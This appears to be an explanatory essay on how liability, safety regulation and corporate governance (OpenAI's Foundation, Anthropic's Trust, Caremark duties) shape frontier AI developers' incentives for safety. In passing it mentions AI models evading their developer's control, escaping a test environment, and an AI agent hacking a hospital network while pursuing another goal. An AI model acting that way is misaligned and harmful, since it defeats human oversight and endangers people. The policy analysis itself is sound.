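# How law can give private frontier AI developers incentives for safety

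## Why might an AI developer take too little care, and what can law change?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They decide how much to spend on testing a model and guarding it against theft and misuse, and whether to hold it back when the tests go badly. If they decide badly, much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product. Economists have long studied the same situation in polluting factories and nuclear power stations, asking whether the party that controls a risk has enough incentive to reduce it. Law can sometimes provide that incentive when it is lacking.

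*Liability for accidents* (2008), a dictionary entry by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, sets out the standard model of how much care is enough. A firm spends an amount x on care. An accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A precaution is therefore worth taking whenever it reduces expected harm by more than it costs. In this model, a firm that had to bear all of h would choose the best level out of self-interest, so a firm that takes too little care must be avoiding some of h.

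### Why a firm may spend too little

A developer may take too little care because the harm often falls on people who had no say in the activity, which economists call an externality. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a brake defect that led Volkswagen to recall more than 8,000 cars, since bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the people who chose the car. They expect AI to cause much harm of this kind. A faulty system that runs part of a power grid could hurt a large share of the public, and future generations cannot penalize the developers who harm them.

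Law can make a firm pay for the harm it causes by letting victims sue, but this works only if the firm has enough money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage the same as one that does $30,000 of damage. A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it may cause therefore has too little reason to prevent it, which is called the judgment-proof problem. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a reactor that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the reactor when it shouldn't be built, and then spend too little on running it safely.

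Suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion can spend $1 billion on safeguards that would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, so spending $1 billion would spare society $5 billion in expected harm. But the firm can lose at most $50 billion, so the safeguards would lower its own expected loss only from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion. A firm that considered only money would therefore not buy them.

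On these numbers, the safeguards start to pay for themselves once the firm is worth $200 billion, provided that courts would make it pay for all the harm it caused. The largest developers are worth far more than that. Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). A firm of that size would buy the safeguards. Whether an AI developer is judgment-proof therefore depends on how large the harm is relative to the firm's value.

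Some harms would exceed the value of even the biggest firm. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone might use AI to release a worse virus. Halving a 1% chance of a $16 trillion loss is worth $80 billion to society, but only $7.5 billion to a firm worth $1.5 trillion, because the firm can lose no more than its own value. It would pay $1 billion for a safeguard that halved the risk, but not $10 billion. The firm's market value is the right measure for deterrence, since shareholders can lose all of it, but it overstates what the firm could pay in compensation, because the shares victims could seize would be worth far less after a catastrophe.

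The type of liability also affects how much a firm must be worth before it buys the safeguards. Under strict liability a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a court would accept the $1 billion safeguards as reasonable care. Under negligence, buying them frees the firm from liability, so it compares $1 billion with its whole expected loss, 1% of its value, and buys once it is worth $100 billion. Under strict liability it would still owe for accidents that happened despite the safeguards, so the threshold is $200 billion. Shavell proved the general version of this result. But under negligence the careful firm never pays for the $5 billion of expected harm that remains, so it has no financial reason to train fewer risky models. Shavell notes that courts find it hard to include the amount of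 an activity in a standard of care, and gives research and development as one example.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, reports strong evidence of this effect in studies of environmental liability. Those studies cover polluters rather than AI labs, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

A developer also has less reason to take care when others can't tell how risky its models are. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network for safety any more than airline passengers can inspect flight software, and they won't pay more for a safer model if they can't tell which one it is. Askell and colleagues point out that waiting to see which models fail is a poor plan when a failure may be irreversible. Regulators who cannot measure the risk may be too strict or too lax.

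Competition also raises the cost of care. Suppose the $1 billion safeguards delay a release, and the delay loses the firm $2 billion in business to a rival. The safeguards now cost the firm $3 billion, and the break-even size rises from $200 billion to $600 billion. Society loses little of that $2 billion, since most of it goes to the rival. Askell and colleagues add that one firm's shortcuts push its rivals to take shortcuts too. They also ask why drug companies, which care just as much about speed, don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market have already made unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them. A safety rule that binds every AI developer at once would remove much of the $2 billion loss.

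All of this assumes that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, because late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better.

### What customers, reputation and fear already do

The developer in these examples cares only about money. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption as a worst case, but say they don't find it plausible. Firms are made up of people, and employees of technology companies have shown that they care what their companies' products do. There is a fair case that developers already have good reasons to be careful.

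Pressure from customers is the strongest part of that case. Shavell observes that if buyers understood a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for dangerous products, and firms would take the right amount of care without any liability. This may be roughly true of failures that affect customers often and visibly. A business will notice if its AI agent deletes its files, and it can switch to another developer. But a business that buys a coding assistant loses nothing when the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen, and it cannot judge how likely that is. Customer pressure is therefore weakest for the rare, large harms to outsiders that a catastrophe would involve.

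Reputation can penalize somewhat more carelessness than lawsuits can, because the public can turn on a firm without proving anything in court. But it doesn't raise the limit on what a firm can lose. Goodwill is part of what makes the developer worth $50 billion, so the loss of its reputation is already counted in that amount.

Founders' fear of dying in a catastrophe, unlike a company's financial losses, is not limited by the company's assets. Friedman reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that has strong private reasons for caution. But Friedman also quotes Elon Musk, the head of the AI developer xAI, who said he had dragged his feet on AI and robots for fear of making *Terminator* real. Musk then decided that it would happen with or without him: "Now it's pedal to the metal". Fear slows a founder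 who thinks holding back would change the outcome, but an equally frightened founder who expects rivals to press on regardless may speed up.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

Some legal tools apply only after an injury, as when a court orders compensation or a prosecutor brings charges over a death. Others, such as a duty to test a model before release, apply before any harm occurs. A fine for skipping the test belongs in this second group, even though the government collects it later, because the developer owes it whether or not anyone is hurt.

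Tools also differ in what they attach to. The table gives examples of each combination; not all of them are law anywhere.

| Aimed at | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Publish safety rules, hire an outside auditor, carry insurance | Pay compensation |
| The model | Pass tests or get permission before release | Withdraw or change it |
| People inside | Directors' duties, protection for whistleblowers | Personal liability or prosecution |

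Whether the law targets the firm or its managers matters most when the firm cannot pay the damages it owes. Managers have less money than their company, but they can go to prison, and Shavell lists criminal liability among the possible answers to this "judgment-proof" problem.

Any such rule has to define the firms and dangers it covers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from July 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A firm that has trained one, or begun to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Larger firms have heavier duties. Because a firm must meet both the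 revenue and spending thresholds, a laboratory that spent $10 billion but sold nothing would be in neither size class, even though its models might be as dangerous as other developers'.

The bill defines catastrophic risk by size and by route. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's conduct must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

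- the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The wording is still changing. The U.S. House of Representatives' June discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* had the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but it left cyber weapons off the first route and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. It also sorted developers by annual revenue alone, with cutoffs at $50 million and $500 million.

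The July bill defines risk mitigation as "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is less demanding than the economists' standard, under which a developer should take another precaution whenever it is worth its cost. If the model in the $1 trillion example brings $20 billion in benefits, it passes the bill's test on a literal reading, because its expected harm without safeguards is $10 billion. The developer then need not spend the $1 billion that would save society $5 billion.

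### Lawsuits or regulation?

Society can encourage care through lawsuits after harm or safety rules before it. The usual starting point for choosing between them is Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (working paper 1983, journal article 1984). It compares the two on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether the firm might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

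One advantage of liability over regulation is that a firm that will have to pay for harm can use everything it knows to choose its precautions, while a regulator has to write rules from outside. Friedman argues that AI developers have more expertise and resources than their regulators, and that the technology moves faster than rules can. For example, a rule that demands audits only above a fixed model size could soon miss smaller models that have become dangerous. But liability also relies on the firm's own judgment of the risks, and developers don't understand their models all that well either. If the $50 billion firm's managers believed that every probability in the example was a tenth of its true size, they would expect the safeguards to save at most $0.5 billion, and no firm that shared their belief would buy them, whatever its size. A government can also reduce the regulator's disadvantage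 by requiring developers to report what their tests found.

For the largest harms, however, developers' limited ability to pay favors safety rules over liability. Friedman uses an estimate of $125 billion for the damage caused by Hurricane Katrina. A developer worth $1.5 trillion might be able to cover that, but one worth $50 billion could not. A startup that had spent its $1 billion on computing might be unable to pay for even the smallest event that the House bill counts as catastrophic. Safety rules don't depend on a firm's wealth in the same way, because the firm has to take precautions before any harm occurs.

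Firms may also escape lawsuits for the harm they cause. Victims of an attack may never learn that a model helped the attacker, and if they do, they must show that its help made a difference. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that courts already struggle to establish what caused an injury when medical AI is involved, even with a human supervising the system, and predicts greater difficulty with models that act on their own in many fields. The textbook remedy is to raise damages, so that a firm that has to pay in only one case out of ten pays ten times the harm. But this may not be enough even for the $1.5 trillion firm. With a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, the safeguards save it an expected $0.5 billion, so it no longer buys them. Multiplying the damages by ten raises the award to $10 trillion, of which the firm can pay only $1.5 trillion. The expected saving rises to $0.75 billion,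 still less than the safeguards' $1 billion price, so the firm still doesn't buy them, even though it is rich enough to pay for the actual harm in full.

Lawsuits cost nothing until harm occurs, whereas a regulator must be funded every year. When lawsuits happen, though, they are expensive. Shavell reports estimates of a dollar or more in costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. For ordinary accidents, the saving from not having a regulator watch millions of drivers can be decisive. The saving matters less here, because few firms train models this large. In the example, a regulator that got one firm to buy the missing safeguards would create $4 billion of net benefit, enough to pay for a good deal of supervision. Both systems can also discourage useful work by mistake. A bad rule can hold up a useful model. Unpredictable courts can also deter useful activity, as Schwartzstein and Shleifer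 (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. They conclude that safety standards set in advance can help firms as well as the public, and that in some situations a firm that meets them should face no liability.

Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, and that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that neither system is always better and that using both is generally better than using one. That result seems to fit frontier AI well. Liability can be effective against harms that a firm could pay for and a victim could trace, and it can address dangers that no regulator thought of, but it is a weak tool against a pandemic.

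In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied to three writers who saw lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, arguing that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI". But the two sides are closer than the title suggests. In the magazine Noema, Weil accepts that a firm has no financial reason to care whether a harm gets worse once it is large enough to bankrupt the firm, and proposes to punish near misses instead. In a post for LawAI, a research institute, Weil concedes that this fails if a catastrophe comes without a near miss first, and that courts could not sensibly make the first laboratory to cut corners pay for what its rivals did to keep up.

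## Can corporate law make a developer's board put safety first?

Liability and safety rules act on a developer from outside, while corporate law governs its directors, who hire and fire the chief executive and can hold back a release. The law of the state that chartered the company sets their duties, wherever the company does business. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that state is Delaware.

### What directors of an ordinary company owe

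Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. They also owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves. Courts enforce both lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors with no personal stake in a decision made it honestly and on adequate information. A shareholder who sues and can't rebut that presumption loses, however badly the decision turned out. Most large companies' charters also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, which Delaware has allowed since 1986.

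The rule protects cautious and reckless boards alike. For the $50 billion developer, $1 billion of safeguards would reduce its own expected losses by only $0.25 billion. If the board buys them, a shareholder suit will almost certainly fail, since the directors can answer that the safeguards protect the firm's reputation and help it keep its researchers. A suit will probably also fail if the board turns them down.

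An ordinary company's board is open to legal challenge when it admits to putting the public ahead of shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defense at the classified-ads site craigslist because the controlling shareholders had adopted it to preserve the site's public-service culture rather than its value to investors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) notes that managers of ordinary companies can get away with sacrificing profit if they do it modestly, subtly or occasionally. A developer that held back its best model for a year would not meet any of these conditions.

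Corporate law leaves a board the least room to put safety first when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. The board of an ordinary AI developer would face the same problem if a careless rival made a high enough bid.

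### What a public benefit corporation changes

A public benefit corporation (PBC) gives directors more freedom to put safety first. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they were informed and disinterested and at least one person of sound judgment would approve of it. Directors can therefore say openly that they held back a model for the public's benefit.

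But the law doesn't tell a board how much weight to give the public. Fried and Reiter point out that a board could give profit a weight of 20% and split the rest between the mission and outsiders. By the same reasoning, it could give profit 90%. They found no Delaware court decision that explains how to weigh these interests.

The people a model might injure can't enforce the duty, because directors of a PBC owe them no duty under the statute. Only shareholders can sue, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Two percent of Anthropic is worth $30 billion at its $1.5 trillion valuation. But because the company is now listed, $2 million worth is enough, which is about 24,100 shares at the offering price reported in *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026). A charity worried about safety could afford that.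 The threshold could fall in the same way at OpenAI, which filed confidentially in June for a possible share sale, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

Winning would be much harder than getting into court. A shareholder would have to show that no sensible person could have approved the board's decision. Even then, the usual charter clause would spare directors from paying damages unless they had a conflict of interest, so the shareholder could normally hope only for an order that the board change its decision.

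The reporting duty is also weak. At least every two years, a PBC must tell its shareholders how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the measures, and assesses the results itself. It doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider certify it. A developer could fill most of its report with medical discoveries and say little about catastrophic risk.

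PBC status has also become easier to adopt and to drop. When the Delaware General Assembly created the form in 2013, an ordinary company needed the approval of 90% of each class of its shares to become a PBC. By 2019, the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) set the threshold at two-thirds, both for becoming a PBC and for ceasing to be one. The current statute has no special threshold for either change. The board proposes a charter amendment, and a majority of the votes is enough unless the charter requires more.

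So the PBC form protects directors who want to spend on safety, but gives other directors little reason to do so. Who chooses the directors matters more, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outsiders a large part in that choice.

### OpenAI: a board with legal power and little else

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion, and left the nonprofit's directors in charge. OpenAI advised every investor to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The directors chose their own successors and owed investors no duty to make money, so they had about as much legal freedom to put safety first as a board could have.

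On November 17, 2023, the board used that freedom to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fried and Reiter conclude from press reports that the directors acted at least partly out of concern that Altman was selling products too hastily and telling them too little, though they allow that the directors may simply have disliked him. Microsoft, which by then owned 49% of the subsidiary, heard the news minutes in advance. It pressed for Altman's return and two days later announced that it would hire him and colleagues. When an OpenAI executive objected that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, one director answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

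About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had first named interim CEO. On November 22, the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and all but one of the directors left.

The board had authority over the company, and no court overruled it. But much of the company's value lay in its employees, who could quit, and Microsoft had the money to hire them and the computers they needed. California, where OpenAI is based, generally refuses to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. A board that halts a model on safety grounds faces the same threat if the people who built the model can rebuild it elsewhere.

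In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a PBC in which the nonprofit would own a large stake but give up control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, had to approve such a change. After talks with them, OpenAI dropped the part about control. The restructuring that took effect on October 28, 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the PBC and these powers and duties:

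- The Foundation appoints every director of the PBC. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the board in a year, but the Foundation can fill the seats again.
- On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider "only the Mission" and may not consider shareholders' financial interests, under the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025).
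- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including that committee's chair, who did not sit on the PBC's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
- The Foundation's directors must report to the attorneys general twice a year and senior people at the PBC every quarter, and the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before any cut to its powers, as *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* explains.

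The rule on safety and security goes well beyond the PBC statute, because it bars OpenAI's directors from weighing a catastrophic risk against revenue, as an ordinary PBC may. But the rule matters only if someone classes the decision as a safety issue, and people can disagree about that. Some would see speeding up a release to match a competitor as a safety decision, and others as a commercial one. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from campaigners who opposed the original plan, says that the charitable mission outranked profit in every decision before 2025 and now does so only for safety and security.

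Who can challenge the directors' decisions also matters. Investors who want more profit have no legal case on safety matters, and those who want more safety must hold at least 2% of an unlisted company to sue. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, put the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion after the restructuring. That makes the whole company worth about $500 billion and a 2% stake about $10 billion. This leaves the attorneys general to police the mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will, the means or the political clout to do so.

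The Foundation is also not very independent of the company. In April 2026 all but one of its directors also sat on the PBC's board, so most of the people supervising the company were also running it. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The dismissal of Altman looks like an attempt to do so, but it failed, which gives later directors a reason not to try again.

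### Anthropic: from the investors' off switch to the founders'

Anthropic's founders chose to give some control of the company to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that elects some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in October 2023. The Trust began with one of five board seats and gained more as Anthropic raised money. By April 2026 it was entitled to fill four of seven. Anthropic selected the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company.

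The Trust has less direct power over safety than OpenAI's Foundation. It can't veto a release, and no clause in Anthropic's charter makes directors ignore profit on safety matters. The trustees must balance the same three interests as the directors. If a planned release alarms them, they can replace the directors they elected and ask the company for information, which it may refuse to give on grounds such as customer confidentiality. Even as a majority of the board, the directors elected by the Trust may not have controlled every decision. Under an investors' agreement that Anthropic had not published when Fried and Reiter wrote, some board decisions could require either a 61% vote, which four of seven directors don't reach, or the approval of a director elected by investors.

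The most important limit on the Trust was a clause that let a large enough majority of stockholders rewrite the Trust without the trustees' consent. The Trust's designers called this clause a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Anthropic did not disclose how large a majority was required, but its lawyers said the threshold would rise over time. If investors could dismiss the trustees, the trustees had a reason to avoid decisions that investors strongly opposed.

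The public share sale changed who controls those votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, under the October filing, a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything stockholders decide, including the election of every director the Trust doesn't choose. The ordinary shares sold to the public can never carry more than 49.9% together. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The Trust still elects a majority of the board, and its right to do so has no end date.

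If those votes also count toward changing the Trust, outside investors can no longer remove it without the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The power to remove it, which Fried and Reiter described as protection for investors, now depends mainly on the founders. That should help safety if the danger comes from impatient shareholders. It is less useful if the founders are in too much of a hurry, because the Trust would have to restrain people who could help to abolish it.

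Two other conditions on the founders' share could matter in a crisis. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. A dispute among the founders over a dangerous model could therefore leave the ordinary stockholders to decide a stockholder vote. The share also lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, after which Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic.

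The founders also have money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that holding. They would keep control after giving those shares away, because the special share carries its votes regardless.

The Trust's membership has also changed. Its first five trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In October 2026 its four members were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People with these backgrounds may be good at noticing when a chief executive is hiding something, but they will need someone else to tell them whether a model's test results are alarming.

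The structure also hasn't kept Anthropic from yielding to competition. Fried and Reiter cite its decision in February 2026 that it would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. There are respectable arguments for the change, since a pause by one firm may achieve little. But the Trust existed at the time, and anyone who expected it to hold the company to its earlier promises should have been disappointed.

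### xAI, Google and Meta

Elon Musk's xAI shows that benefit corporation status can mean little without an independent body behind it. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and dropped the status in May 2024 without announcing it publicly. It kept describing itself in court as a benefit corporation for about another year. It has since become part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

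Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to ordinary for-profit companies whose founders hold most of the votes through special shares. Mark Zuckerberg could decide that Meta will spend heavily on safety, and other shareholders could neither make him do this nor vote him out for it. These companies have more to lose from a disaster than a stand-alone lab does. Google, for example, could lose its search and advertising businesses as well as its AI business, so the problem of harm exceeding the firm's value is less severe.

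| Developer | Who chooses the directors | What they must weigh on safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The mission only |
| Anthropic | The Trust chooses a majority; the founders' share decides the rest | The mission, shareholders and people affected, in any proportion |
| Google, Meta | Shareholders, with founders holding most votes | The interests of the company and its shareholders |

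### Can guardians of a mission backfire?

Most critics worry that bodies like the Foundation and the Trust will do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that these bodies may also do too much and so damage their own cause.

Their argument starts from a conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want a return, but people those investors didn't choose decide how much of it to sacrifice. The conflict is mild at other foundation-controlled companies, such as Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, because the foundation depends on the company's dividends for income. Pursuing a goal like "benefit all of humanity", by contrast, may mean giving up profit.

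Fried and Reiter then claim that nothing holds the guardians to their mission. A company can pay directors to raise profits because it can measure profits, but it can't pay them for benefiting humanity, and nobody can dismiss them for failing to. Fried and Reiter call the guardians "agents without principals", who might be timid or rash.

Their evidence of rashness is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the conglomerate Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed that independent directors who picked their own successors would protect the brand and its social mission, while Unilever ran the business. This worked for two decades without an open breach. Then, in July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they wanted to end sales in the occupied territories. The decision hurt Unilever's investors,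 as American states sold the company's securities, customers boycotted it, and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors tried to remove Altman and nearly destroyed the company, but he stayed and they lost their seats. Some of the most safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever and Murati, later left to start competing firms. Fried and Reiter conclude that fully independent guardians can be "worse than useless", and that Anthropic was wise to give investors a way to remove its guardians.

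The facts are mostly right, but two cases are too few to support much of a generalization, and they also fit another explanation, that both boards lost because they were too weak to finish what they had started. Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a boycott, but Unilever controlled the operations and could undo it. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't keep the staff. A kill switch would have made both boards weaker still. It is also unclear how much of the investors' losses the Ben & Jerry's directors caused. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost billions in market value during the dispute, but its shares also fell sharply in January 2022 over a failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business.

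Morley and colleagues wrote before the crisis at OpenAI, but their case for the Trust, which they call a "modest experiment", can serve as a reply. They argue that the trustees are accountable, since they face reappointment every year and must consult the company on new members, and the company or large, long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the Trust's terms. The lawyers also reject the idea of a sharp conflict between mission and profit, because Anthropic's founders believe a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales.

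This reply is right that annual terms are a real check, though the other trustees decide on reappointment. Its second half is less convincing. If safety and profit always went together, ordinary directors would look after both and Anthropic would not need a Trust. The Trust is useful only when the two conflict, which is when stockholders would want to use the failsafe. Fried and Reiter expect investors to hold back if humanity is really in danger. That seems optimistic, because people in such a dispute would probably disagree about whether the danger was real.

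Their most troubling point for AI policy is that if only one or two developers have guardians, the others will rush to take up whatever profitable work those firms abandon. And if the two existing examples frighten investors, few other firms will adopt guardians voluntarily. OpenAI's Foundation is already moving toward the calmer Hershey model, since its $130 billion stake pays for its charitable work. That makes another open revolt less likely, but it also gives the Foundation a reason to let a lucrative release go ahead.

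### The duty to watch for disaster

Every Delaware company's board, PBC or not, also has a duty to monitor the company's risks. The duty comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a suit over a health care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referrals. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's later version of the test, directors are liable if they made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Either failure counts as bad faith, so the charter clause that excuses careless directors doesn't protect them.

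The judge in *Caremark* called failure of oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and judges dismiss most of these cases. The lawsuit belongs to the company, so shareholders must first show that most of the board is too compromised to decide fairly whether to bring it. They must do so before they can question witnesses, using press reports and whatever board records they can obtain. They must also plead facts that suggest the directors knew they were failing in their duty, not just that they oversaw the company badly.

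In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders defeated a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination for years. The board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to pass on such reports, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject. The company argued that it had complied with food safety regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that compliance did not show that the board had monitored food safety. Because Blue Bell made only ice cream, the court considered food safety "mission critical" and said the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

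In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to a much larger company, Boeing, and let a shareholder suit against its directors proceed. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators had allowed the plane into service with flawed flight-control software. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board had no regular way of hearing about internal safety complaints, and that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety-related experience and appoint an ombudsperson for some of its engineers.

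An AI company's board could meet this standard fairly easily. It would need to make a committee responsible for catastrophic risk and put the subject on its agenda at fixed intervals and before major releases. Dangerous test results and warnings from staff would have to reach the directors even if the chief executive preferred otherwise. When the directors received a warning, such as a report that a model had escaped its test environment, the board should record in its minutes what they asked and did. The duty would probably apply most strongly to OpenAI and Anthropic, because AI is nearly their whole business, as ice cream was for Blue Bell.

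The duty doesn't require the board to make the safe choice. Directors can read an alarming report, discuss it for an afternoon and release the model anyway, because that is a business judgment. But directors who know that shareholders may later read their minutes have a reason to ask questions, and managers find it harder to hide a bad result when they have to present it to a committee.

The duty is also stronger when the company has broken a law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers had used its product to break into customers' networks, and the full board had reportedly gone about two years without discussing cybersecurity. But the shareholders could not show that the company had violated any binding rule, and the harm came from criminals outside the company. An AI developer whose model helped a terrorist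 would be in a similar position, unless it had ignored a legal duty.

New safety laws therefore matter to directors even when the fines are small. A board cannot lawfully choose to violate a safety statute, even if the penalty costs less than complying. In a 2011 case about a fatal coal mine explosion, the Court of Chancery wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". If a law requires a developer to follow its published safety framework, directors who knowingly let it do otherwise risk having to pay with their own money. That risk could worry them more than a fine that the company pays.

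In practice, though, directors rarely have to pay with their own money. Insurers paid the Boeing settlement, and the money went to Boeing, not to the families of the dead. Suits like these compensate the company for its own losses, so they can't make a board take account of harm beyond that. If a $1 trillion catastrophe destroyed the $50 billion developer, its shareholders could claim at most about $50 billion from the directors, who with their insurers could pay only a small part of it. The settlement also didn't end Boeing's safety problems. In January 2024, less than two years after the court approved it, a panel blew off another 737 Max in flight.

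Companies can also leave Delaware. SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, and a Texas law passed the next year lets listed companies block such suits by shareholders who own less than 3% of the stock.

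## When must a developer pay for harm its model causes?

A suit like the one against Boeing's directors returns money to the company, so victims outside it need another way to get compensation. Tort law lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. In the United States, state judges have made most of its rules case by case, and legislatures can change them.

Suppose a hospital loses its computers for two days. Doctors can't open scans or medical records, ambulances have to drive elsewhere, and a patient dies. In one version, a criminal gang used an AI model to find a weakness in the network and write the attack. In another, nobody intended an attack, but an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little human direction) broke in while pursuing some other goal. In both cases, the patient's family and the hospital want the developer to pay.

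### Suing for negligence

The obvious claim for people harmed by a model is negligence. They have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached that duty, and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

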